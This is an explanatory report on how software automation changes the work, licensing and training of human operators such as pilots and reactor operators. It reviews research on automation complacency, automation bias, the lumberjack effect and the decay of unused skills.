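# Training, Certifying and Trusting the Operators of Software-Controlled Systems

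## What changes for an operator when software takes control?

An operator is a person who controls or supervises a technical system while it runs, such as an airline pilot, a ship's officer, a reactor operator, a grid dispatcher or a driver. Software now does much of the moment-to-moment control in these jobs. Autopilots hold an aircraft's heading and height, digital controllers keep a chemical process at its set temperature, and driving software keeps a car in its lane. The operator now mostly monitors the system and has to step in when the equipment fails or meets conditions its designers did not provide for. Many operators' licences date from when people worked the controls themselves, and regulators now have to decide how much of the old licence to keep.

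### The same shift, before and after

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants such as chemical works. She gives enough detail to compare one operator's shift under manual and automatic control.

Under manual control, operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process is doing before they take charge. During the shift, they move the process from one level to another by hand. A skilled operator does this with few actions and the output settles quickly at the new value, while a beginner overshoots, corrects, and makes the output swing around the target. Because operators read certain instruments in order to act, they tend to notice odd behaviour in those instruments, though perhaps not in others. They also keep in mind a set of predictions and half-made decisions about the next hour,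 which takes time to build up.

After automation, a controller makes the changes the operator used to make, usually better. The operator watches displays, answers alarms and may fill in a log. Many shifts require no action, although in some plants start-up is still manual and only normal running and shutdown are automatic. When something goes wrong, the operator has to work out what has failed and then either call a more experienced colleague or take over. By then the process is behaving strangely, and the operator has little sense of what it was doing ten minutes earlier. Some operators did not accept the new job. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process back to manual.

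When software takes control, the operator's job becomes what engineers call supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, defines this as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Thomas Sheridan's *Automation* divides the work into six functions: planning what the automation should do, programming it, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience. Manual operators also plan and diagnose, but supervisory operators spend most of their time monitoring. They rarely have to diagnose a problem or intervene, and they tend to have to do both at once.

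How much of the operator's old job remains depends on what the software does. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that software can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying out the action. In a process plant, a screen that collects every temperature automates acquisition. A program that extrapolates the trend and warns of overheating automates analysis. If the program also recommends opening a cooling valve, it automates the decision, and if it opens the valve itself, it automates the action too. Designers can automate each function to a different degree.

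This scheme refined an older ten-step scale by Sheridan and William Verplank, which ran from fully manual to fully automatic. In a 2020 text hosted by the STS Roundtable, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that a single scale implies that more automation always means less human control, and he quotes Sheridan's surprise that people had taken the levels so seriously. The finer distinction is useful for certification because two jobs with the same title can give operators different amounts of practice. Operators still decide and act many times a shift if their software only gathers and analyses information, but they get no practice in either if it also decides and acts.

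### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's paper is only a few pages long, but 1,800 scholarly works had cited it by November 2016. Barry Strauch, a retired US accident investigator, reported that count in a 2017 tribute that reused her title, *Ironies of Automation*.

Her argument starts with the designer, who may regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system. Designers also make errors, which can become a major source of operating problems. A designer who automates everything possible also leaves people with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and may have given little thought to helping anyone do them.

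The operator must still watch that the automation works and take over when it does not. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use, especially the sense of how far and when to move a control. After a long period of monitoring, a former expert may therefore handle the plant like a beginner, make it oscillate, and be unable to tell whether the fault or their own clumsy control is the cause. Yet operators usually take over because something is wrong with the process, which requires more skill than normal operation.

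Operators' ability to diagnose problems declines in a similar way. People most easily recall knowledge they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Without practice, they struggle to understand classroom theory and don't retain it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

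Bainbridge thought monitoring, which looks like the easier duty, was in one respect impossible. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where almost nothing happens. So the plant needs alarms, and someone must notice when they fail. Requiring operators to keep a log helps little, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even a fully attentive operator could not check each decision as the computer makes it, because the plant's owners installed the computer to decide faster than a person, on more variables and by more exact criteria. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the owners automated the decisions because human judgement was not good enough to make them, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to check them.

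Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because operators rarely have to step in and so get little practice on the job.

Some of Bainbridge's argument is reasoning that needs no experiment. In any industry, a designer who automates task by task will leave some tasks to the operator. Her point about checking decisions holds wherever they are too fast or complex for a person to follow, though a person can sometimes spot a bad result without following the decision. A pilot can see that the aircraft is descending towards a hill without retracing the autopilot's calculations. Other steps are claims of fact, and she cited evidence for only some of them. She cited studies for the smoothness of expert control, and Norman Mackworth's 1950 research for the half-hour limit on watchkeeping. She cited none for the decay of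 control skills, or for her statement that operators stop monitoring effectively once automation has run well for a long time. Much of her argument depends on those two claims, and researchers have since had to measure both, under the names of skill fade and automation complacency.

Early experiments partly supported Bainbridge. Wickens and Kessel, whose work Strauch describes, found that people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored automation. But Bainbridge herself cited a more mixed result from Ephrath and Young. Overall performance was better under manual control when there was a single control loop, but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator. *Modeling Human-Automation Function Allocation Effectiveness in Rail* (Brooks, Subrahmaniyan and colleagues, 2017), a freight-train study of General Electric's own driving software,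 partly funded by the US rail regulator, reported evidence that appropriate automation can improve a locomotive engineer's vigilance. General Electric had an interest in that finding, but the cockpit and rail results still count against reading Bainbridge as saying that all automation makes every operator worse.

In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) extend Bainbridge's reasoning. They argue that specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have treated variation in human performance as a defect, even though it closes the gap between work as designers imagine it and work as people do it. In one of their examples, anaesthetic teams reconfigured a new monitoring system before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. The argument is conceptual and includes no measure of how often such improvisation helps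 or does harm. An examination that tests whether operators follow procedures would miss this part of their work. Bainbridge had already noted that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence.

Her remedies depend on how fast a failure develops and whether the process can safely stop. The plant should shut itself down where shutdown is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. A well-practised person can handle slower failures. She proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift to keep operators in practice, or simulator training where that suggestion is "laughable". Since no simulator can reproduce an unknown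 fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies.

### What a traditional licence certifies

A traditional licence certifies that a person was competent on the day of the test and sets conditions meant to maintain that competence. The US rules for reactor operators, eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987), include all the usual parts of such a licence. This report uses the July 2026 text from the online edition of the US Code of Federal Regulations.

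An applicant takes a written examination on topics sampled from fourteen subjects, ranging from reactor theory to emergency procedures. The operating test combines a walk through the plant with exercises, normally on a simulator. The applicant must also have carried out, as a trainee, at least five significant control manipulations that affect the reactor's power or its reactivity, which governs whether the chain reaction grows or dies down. A physician examines every applicant and re-examines every licence holder every two years.

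After that, the holder must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours on shift under the direction of a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant, before resuming work. The holder must also requalify in training cycles of at most 24 months, with a comprehensive written examination and an annual operating test. The licence expires after six years, or earlier if the holder leaves the employer. When deciding whether to renew it, the regulator considers the holder's health, requalification results and past performance.

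Under the recency rule, a shift counts if the person held a licensed position on the crew and carried out its duties, however often he or she touched a control. Hours on shift were a fair proxy for practice when operators spent most of their time moving controls, but an operator who mostly watches can satisfy the rule for years with very little handling of the plant. Maintaining the skill then depends almost entirely on the requalification programme and its annual test.

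Regulators never license only the individual operator. They also approve the equipment, on evidence that the design is safe, and the operating organisation (the company or body that runs the system and employs the operators), on evidence about its procedures, staffing, training and maintenance. In aviation, the aircraft design has a type certificate, the pilot has a licence, and the airline has an air operator certificate, in which "operator" means the airline. American reactor rules likewise call the individual the "licensee" and the company the "facility licensee".

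An operator's licence formally belongs to one person, but it depends heavily on the company. Under the rules in eCFR, the company must request the examination, certify that the applicant has completed its training, and show that it needs another operator. It may write and grade the written examination if the regulator approves the examination beforehand. It also develops the requalification programme, again subject to approval. A weak training department can therefore undermine the operator's licence.

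### Credited human actions and the choice they leave

Credited human actions, which are actions by people that a system's safety analysis relies on, link the approval of equipment to the approval of its operators. For example, if the analysis shows that a reactor core stays cool only if someone opens a valve within ten minutes, the plant's approval is only as sound as the operators' ability to open that valve in time.

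The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described one case in *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), a warning to reactor owners. If Salem Unit 2 loses coolant, its emergency cooling system first draws on a storage tank and must later switch to recirculating water. The switch involved automatic valve movements and more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the company introduced what was in effect a new procedure, which assumed that operators had 11.3 minutes to complete the switch after a small leak. The NRC found too little empirical evidence to support the shortened time in the worst case, in which one valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, the crew trials left out the extra steps it would require, and the analysis ignored credible operator errors. Licensing the operators could not have exposed these problems, because they lay in the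 company analysts' assumptions about the operators.

*Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions*, by Lewis, Persensky and colleagues, gives NRC reviewers a two-phase method for such cases. Reviewers first screen a changed action for its importance to risk, then examine whether people can reliably perform the important ones. In *Important Human Actions for Advanced Reactors*, Park, Mortenson and colleagues (2025) argue that because the screening relies on calculated risk measures, it may miss actions that matter to safety but score low, such as returning a valve to its proper position after maintenance. Human mistakes may therefore still affect safety at a plant with no credited human actions.

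Regulators can approach licensing in three ways, and the choice depends on what a person must still do when the software fails, and how soon. They can keep requiring full manual competence because, as Bainbridge argued, operators take over when the plant is hardest to handle. Operating organisations would then have to pay for the practice that normal work no longer supplies. Regulators can instead certify people to supervise, testing them on monitoring, diagnosis and a limited set of takeovers. This is reasonable if failures are slow or familiar, but dangerous if a rare failure demands handling that nobody has practised. Or they can drop the individual licence and rely on approving the system and the organisation that runs it. In 2026 the United States moved some way towards this third option for one class of reactor. Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*,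 a plant belongs to that class only if, among other conditions, its design meets the safety criteria without relying on human action to mitigate an accident. At these plants, the law firm Perkins Coie explains, individually licensed operators are replaced by "generally licensed" ones, who work under a permission that covers the whole group.

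## Why do people miss the failures of reliable automation?

When automation has worked for months without a fault, the people who supervise it tend to check it less, and some miss a fault when one occurs. Bainbridge asserted this in 1983 without citing evidence. Psychologists began testing the claim in the early 1990s, mostly on volunteers at desktop simulators, and have repeatedly found the effect. They still disagree about whether checking less is a mistake and how far the results apply to professionals at real controls.

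### Complacency, automation bias and vigilance

Operators can miss a failure because of declining vigilance, automation complacency or automation bias. Vigilance, the ability to keep looking out for a rare signal, declines with time on watch. Bainbridge's half-hour limit describes this decline, which affects anyone watching a quiet source, whether or not software controls it. Automation complacency means checking automation too seldom to catch its failures, typically because it has been reliable. A complacent operator may be alert and busy with another task. Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or missing a problem the automation fails to flag, despite available evidence to the contrary.

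In a chemical plant, declining vigilance, complacency and automation bias could each lead to an overheated vessel. An operator whose vigilance has declined has watched a steady temperature trace for an hour and no longer notices small changes. A complacent operator is busy with a maintenance request and has not checked the trace since the shift began, because the controller has always held the temperature steady. An operator with automation bias starts the spare cooling pump because a program reports that the main one has failed, although the display shows the main pump running and a valve closed. Psychologists call this an error of commission. It would be an error of omission if the operator did nothing while the temperature visibly climbed, because the program raised no alarm.

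Early definitions treated complacency as a fault of character. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports, defined it as "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance" (quoted in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's 2019 review for the American research organisation MITRE). In a 2010 review, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention.

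According to Parasuraman and Manzey, operators with several tasks must divert attention from something, and they choose the automation that seems to need it least. Complacent operators check the instruments that would reveal a failure less often. Operators with automation bias check the data behind a recommendation less, or look at it without taking it in. Each uneventful shift suggests that they divided their attention well, so they give the automation a little less, until a failure occurs. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both problems affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

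Pilots' incident reports fit this account. Gawron describes an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992, in which failure to monitor was the major problem. The most frequent reason was distraction by another task, ahead of poor vigilance and over-reliance on automation. These categories depend on the analyst, however. Gawron gives the December 1972 Eastern Air Lines crash near Miami as an example of distraction, while Wickens's lecture slides, *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, list it under over-reliance on the autopilot. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, both labels can describe the same event, because a distracted crew is relying on the autopilot to fly.

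If complacency comes from competition for attention, as they argue, it should shrink when the operator has nothing else to do, which an explanation based on boredom does not predict.

### What the experiments found

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had already tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). In their two experiments, 40 people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while software monitored the aircraft's systems. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes more fully what appears to be the main experiment, with 24 adults aged 19 to 43.

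Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. Usually the software detected this fault, lit a red warning light and corrected it in four seconds. When the software missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault reset itself.

For one group, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for half of this group and 9 of 16 (56.25%) for the other half. For another group, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants that the software was not completely reliable, that they had to catch any faults it missed, and that they should focus on steering and fuel.

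In the first block, the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the software's failures they caught. In every later block, the group whose software changed in reliability did better. Its detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the software's fault detection. The constant-reliability group's detection rate then rose but remained below the other group's.

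Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The attentional account predicts this result, but declining vigilance is hard to reconcile with it, since watching gauges is duller with nothing else to do.

The main experiment did not show that more reliable automation makes people check less, though people often cite these experiments as proof that it does. Within the constant group, participants whose software caught 87.5% of faults did not differ significantly from those whose software caught 56.25%. The results depended instead on whether reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues explained this in their 1992 report with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and that each similar encounter strengthens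 the view. When the software's reliability keeps changing, the view never settles. The comparison between high and low reliability was weak, though, because each half of the constant group had only about six members, if the main groups were of equal size.

In another experiment in the same report, 18 young adults did two tasks by hand while software did a third. The experimenters asked them to note small irregularities in the automated task and report them afterwards. Participants reported 50% of the irregularities when the software steered, 40% when it monitored the gauges and 25% when it managed fuel, the most complex of the three tasks. To discourage participants from hunting for irregularities, the experimenters did not ask for a report after every block, so the figures are only a rough measure of how closely people supervised the software.

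In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) raised reliability to realistic levels, because software that misses one fault in eight is a poor model of an autopilot. In two studies, participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures. Bailey and Scerbo also tested whether participants would notice a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring. Participants also did worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays were harder to interpret. As reliability rose, they trusted the system more and monitored it less well.

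So reliability itself does seem to matter over a wide enough range. A test with a single failure resembles the real job, but each participant can only catch it or miss it, so a group's detection rate is a rough estimate. Three sessions are also short compared with years of service.

*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity* (Bailey, 2004), a dissertation that appears to cover the same two studies, adds that participants who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored worse. Other evidence suggests that a questionnaire would still be a poor way to screen operators. Wickens points out that people's stated trust in automation often correlates only weakly with how much they actually depend on it. People use systems they distrust when they are overloaded or when their employer requires it. Calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how reliable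 the system is, therefore has to be judged from behaviour.

Gawron describes a study by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 undergraduates completed a questionnaire on their potential for complacency. Those with high scores did worse at both monitoring and steering. Scores on the questionnaire also correlated strongly (0.71) with everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs, so it may largely have picked out absent-minded people.

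Even when people see a failure, they do not always change their behaviour. In experiments by Victor Riley, which Gawron also describes, participants could choose whether to let software do a simple sorting task. Students were no less likely to use it after it had failed. When Riley repeated the experiment with pilots, a third of them kept using the software the whole time it was failing.

All these experiments used failures that an attentive person could see. Automation can also get slightly worse without visibly failing. People who check the output of AI systems may face this problem after an update or a change in the data. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) re-analyses an experiment in which 60 people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an automated aid. The aid began at 75% or 90% reliability, then either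 stayed there or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning. The analysis estimates how large the drop had to be for a participant to have a 50% chance of having reported a failure after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 trials.

Even a person who recognised every error could not reliably tell early on that an aid's reliability had fallen from 90% to 85%. In 20 trials, an aid makes two errors on average at 90% and three at 85%. But an aid that is still 90% reliable will, by chance, make three or more errors in 20 trials about a third of the time. Over 100 trials, the averages are 10 and 15 errors, and an unchanged aid still makes 15 or more about 7% of the time. If an inspector misses such a small decline, complacency may not be the cause. Telling the inspector to pay more attention will not help much, but a running count of errors might.

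### The failure most operators never meet

In the main 1993 experiment, even the more reliable software failed about once every five minutes. In a well-designed aircraft or power plant, a particular kind of failure may be so rare that most operators never see it.

Suppose that the software fails on average once every 100,000 hours, and that an operator supervises it for 1,800 hours a year over a 30-year career. The expected number of failures in those 54,000 hours is 0.54. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, about 58% of operators (e^−0.54) will encounter no failures in their careers, about 31% will encounter exactly one, and about 10% will encounter two or more. In any one year, an operator's chance of encountering a failure is under 2%.

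An organisation that employs 1,000 such operators, each supervising a separate system, should however expect 18 failures a year. Wickens calls such events "black swans". They are rare, but they do occur across the whole population of users, even though the typical individual never encounters one.

An operator also learns very little about the software from a career without failures. If it failed once in a million hours instead, 95% of operators would go a whole career without a failure. If it failed once in 18,000 hours, more than five times the rate in the example, about 5% still would. An operator with 30 years' experience may sincerely report that the system never fails, and that report would be consistent with any of these rates.

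Checking seems just as unrewarding to the operator. Suppose the software fails once in 100,000 hours, and the operator checks it every five minutes for five seconds. That makes 1.2 million checks per failure, or about 1,670 hours of looking, almost a full working year. The checks may still be worth making. If each one reliably catches a failure in time, and a missed failure would cost $100 million, a check saves about $83 on average. But for most operators, all 648,000 checks in a career find nothing, so anyone who learned only from results would conclude that checking was pointless.

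Real software failures are less evenly spread than in this calculation. They often depend on particular conditions, such as an unusual combination of sensor readings, so an operator who regularly works in those conditions may encounter several while colleagues encounter none. A bad update can also cause the same failure at many sites in one week. Both patterns make personal experience an even poorer guide to how often the system fails.

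People seem to learn something from experiencing a failure that they do not learn from hours of reliable service. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey gave participants an aid that identified faults in a simulated process and helped manage them. They varied how long people used the aid before it failed, and whether that failure was the first or second they had experienced. Experiencing a failure had stronger effects than using the aid for longer before it failed. Wickens argues that people in general learn more robustly from experience than from description, and he recommends showing operators a first failure in training.

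### How much checking is enough?

Operators may be right to check less when nearly every check finds nothing. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection in 2000, arguing that a missed failure does not by itself prove complacency. Someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them fails, even if they divide their attention in the best possible way. To call operators complacent, researchers must first work out how often the operators should have checked, and then show that they checked less often than that.

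A simple model gives a standard of this kind. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the number of failures per hour, L the loss for each hour that a failure goes unnoticed, and T the time between checks. A failure will go unnoticed for T/2 on average, so the total cost per hour is

c/T + λLT/2.

The combined loss from checking and from unnoticed failures is lowest when the interval between checks is T = √(2c/λL), where c is the loss from each check, λ is the failure rate, and L is the loss per unit of time that a failure goes unnoticed. If the software becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval is ten times longer, so an operator who rightly checked every six minutes should now check once an hour. A failure will then go unnoticed for half an hour on average instead of three minutes, and an accident investigator may well call that complacency. Yet the average loss from unnoticed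 failures per hour of operation has fallen by nine-tenths, and the operator has more time for other work.

The objection has some force against the 1993 experiment. To be sure of catching every fault the software missed, participants would have had to check all four gauges at least every ten seconds while also steering and moving fuel between tanks. The experimenters had told them to focus on those two tasks. Nobody had calculated how many failures an ideal participant would have caught under those instructions, so a low detection rate alone does not show that anyone divided their attention badly.

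But optimal checking does not easily explain the results. An ideal participant would check more often when the software failed more often. The software missed seven faults in each block for the group whose software was constantly poor, and an average of 4.5 for the group with changing reliability. The first group had more reason to check but did worse. They seem to have settled on a view of the software and stopped revising it, which is an error even by Moray and Inagaki's standard. However, the groups were very small, and the researchers recorded which faults people caught, not where they looked.

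The model also assumes that the loss grows steadily with delay. In many safety-critical systems, delay does little harm until a deadline, after which the damage is severe. If a reactor's safety analysis assumes that an operator will notice a failure within ten minutes, hourly checks will usually be too late, however rare the failure is. In a car the deadline may be a few seconds, as it was when an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018. The deadline then determines how often the operator must check. In the earlier example, checking every ten minutes means 600,000 checks for every failure, and probably no one could keep that up for a whole career. Designers should provide an alarm or an automatic response instead of relying on such frequent checks.

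Calling an operator "complacent" should therefore imply less blame than it usually does. Operators who check less than the ideal have made a mistake, but those who follow a sensible checking schedule can still miss a failure without having made one, and disciplining or retraining them will not change the risk. A standard for adequate checking is often easier to set for automation bias, because an investigator can list the readings that would have exposed a wrong recommendation and see whether the operator looked at them.

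### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

How people cope with a failure depends partly on how reliable the software is and partly on how much of the job it does. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted software as having a higher degree of automation if it took over later functions, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information, or if it did more of a given function.

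Studies have found a trade-off called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. People and software together performed better with a higher degree of automation as long as the software worked. When it broke down and people had to do the task themselves, those who had relied on more automation tended to do worse. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation between degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 after a breakdown. The correlation between degree of automation and situation awareness, a person's grasp of what the system is doing and will do next, was −0.29. The losses were greatest when the software selected the action as well as analysing information.

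These figures are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. The researchers ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, because few of the original studies reported effect sizes. Only nine of the 18 studies measured performance after a breakdown. In all but four of them, the participants were students.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among professionals. Licensed nuclear crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-plant simulator with differing amounts of automation. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. The researchers did not find the expected differences in workload or in performance when something failed.

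Jamieson and Skraaning had expected trouble with the theory. Their paper *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) described four studies on what they called the "road to disillusionment". In a reply to a critic, they argued that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. If so, researchers cannot use experiments on simple tasks to deduce how a control-room crew will perform, and have to study the complex work directly.

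*Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation) is a reply by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defending their own meta-analysis. Their main objection is that the automation in the nuclear study never failed. A valve in the plant failed, while the computerised system that helped crews carry out procedures kept working. An aid designed to help manage faults might well help crews deal with a stuck valve, but that would not show how they would cope if the aid itself gave wrong instructions or stopped working.

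This objection is valid within limits, but it also means that the lumberjack effect applies to fewer cases. Operators often face broken equipment while their software works normally. For those cases, the nuclear study is more relevant than an experiment in which the software fails for no visible reason.

Wickens and colleagues also dispute the finding on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning had asked crews to judge which plant measurements were important. A well-trained operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is currently open, and taking over requires knowing whether it is open. This objection seems right, and it removes most of the support for the claim that automation improved awareness. In their own ratings, the crews reported more difficulty staying involved in the process when the degree of automation was higher, and Wickens and colleagues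 think this contrary evidence deserved more weight.

The study also had only eight crews. Even if each crew works under every condition, a difference must be very large, about 1.2 standard deviations, for a simple comparison of two conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A very large effect on these crews is therefore unlikely, but a moderate one could easily have gone undetected. Finally, the researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not compare the benefits of automation with its drawbacks.

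Neither side has shown what happens when a highly automated aid fails while an experienced crew is using it. Wickens and colleagues concede that their meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and describe the question as open. A regulator should not assume that the average effect in the meta-analysis applies to a control room, or that experienced crews are immune to it.

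### From students to professionals

The basic mechanism probably carries over to professionals, who also have to divide their attention. In the incident reports, pilots failed to monitor when another task distracted them. Riley's pilots kept using failing automation, and Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices. Nothing here suggests that a licence or long service protects an operator. Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse with experience, and the calculation above shows why decades of uneventful work need not make anyone better at spotting a rare failure.

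Detection rates from experiments do not carry over to real work, because the two differ in ways that have opposite effects on detection. Real failures are far rarer, which should make people less ready for them. But experimenters usually make their software fail at random, so participants cannot learn when to be suspicious. An experienced pilot or reactor operator often knows the conditions in which the automation is more likely to fail and can watch it more closely then. Professionals also have alarms, procedures and colleagues that may catch what they miss, and they have far more to lose than a volunteer in a laboratory.

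Which of these differences matters more depends on the control room. To find out how likely a crew is to notice a particular failure, an analyst has to test trained crews on that failure without warning them, at their own controls and with their usual other work to do. Even then, crews in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong, so they will probably notice the failure more often than they would on an ordinary night shift.

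## Which skills fade when software does the work, and how fast?

An operator may handle a takeover badly because they have lost the necessary skill, or because software did the work from the start and they never learned it. An operator may also still have the skill but perform worse only while the software is present, for instance because of automation complacency. People often call all three problems "deskilling", but the remedies differ. Refresher practice can restore a lost skill, while a skill never learned needs full initial training. Neither will help operators much if they still have the skill but have stopped using it because the software is there.

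Each problem also needs its own test. To show skill fade, researchers have to test the same people without the software before and after a period in which they don't use the skill. To show that people never acquired a skill, researchers have to compare the unaided performance of those who trained with the software and those who trained without it. To find out whether the software changes behaviour only while people have it, researchers can take it away and see whether performance recovers. Few studies make these comparisons cleanly.

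### How fast unused skills decay

The most direct evidence on how skills fade comes from experiments in which people learn a task, stop practising, and are tested later. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 such results from studies with 8,719 participants. They measured loss as an effect size, d, the change in average performance divided by the spread of scores between people. Their main estimate for more than a year without practice is −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then does worse than about 92% of trainees did straight after training.

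Their detailed results, however, do not show a steady decline.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | about 0 |
| 1–7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Arthur and colleagues report a correlation of −0.51 between these eight intervals and performance. Without the same-day group, it shrinks to about −0.07. The intervals come from different experiments with different tasks, so people may lose less skill at an easy task in two months than at a hard one in ten days. Half the results come from tests within a week of training, and only three from tests after more than a year. The analysis is good evidence that people lose skills they do not practise, but it provides little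 evidence of how fast.

Tatel and Ackerman's *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) used far more data, with 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports, and treated time as a continuous variable. It covered procedural skills that involve movement. With each additional month of disuse, accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations and speed by 0.06. People had lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. If the monthly rate stays constant, accuracy falls by nearly one standard deviation over a year without practice.

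Regulators should not copy these figures into a recency rule, because they are averages over many tasks and levels of training. An operator with 20 years' experience may forget more slowly than someone who has just learned a task. Operators who supervise software also get some practice, and Tatel and Ackerman identify occasional chances to perform as one factor that may change the rate of forgetting. The figures may also understate how much skill people lose. Tatel and Ackerman warn that researchers need to separate what people retain from what they relearn during the test. Someone who gets several attempts in a test improves along the way, but an operator in a real takeover may get only one.

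In the results that Arthur and colleagues pooled, people also lost less on physical tasks (−0.75) than on cognitive ones (−1.15), and much less speed (−0.32) than accuracy (−1.00). These averages combine all the intervals, so they mainly describe losses over days and weeks. People did far worse when the test conditions differed from the training conditions (−2.07) than when they were similar (−0.94). Only four results support the larger figure, but it is a reason for concern when operators train in one setting and may have to take over in another.

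Overlearning, or continuing to practise after first getting a task right, should slow the loss of skill. Someone who needs ten attempts to perform without error and then does ten more has overlearned by 100%. Earlier reviewers considered overlearning the most important influence on retention, and a 1992 meta-analysis by Driskell and colleagues found a moderate benefit. Arthur and colleagues could add little, because only 30 of their 178 results included the amount of overlearning, and those amounts covered a narrow range. They also questioned the concept, since people keep improving after their first error-free attempt and "overlearning" may just be more learning. Either way, a trainee who has only just passed is likely to fall below the required standard sooner than one who kept practising.

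### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots spend hundreds of hours a year in the cockpit while software does most of the handling, so their manual skills get partial practice. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) started from a 1971 study in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without any flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

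Casner and colleagues looked for the same split in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, all volunteers, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a full simulator, they flew with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to move the controls), and by hand from the basic instruments alone. All 16 had practised flying from basic instruments in their early training, but only two still did so at least sometimes.

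The pilots' handling was mostly sound. On the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed in 15% of cases when flying from basic instruments and 8% on autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Speed control deteriorated most in the busy climb after an abandoned landing, where they strayed in 12 of 32 cases in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

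The pilots had much more trouble when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly. But four of them read an altitude off the chart, said it aloud, and then did not descend to it. Seven misjudged where to abandon the approach by two nautical miles or more, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the sequence without such an error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

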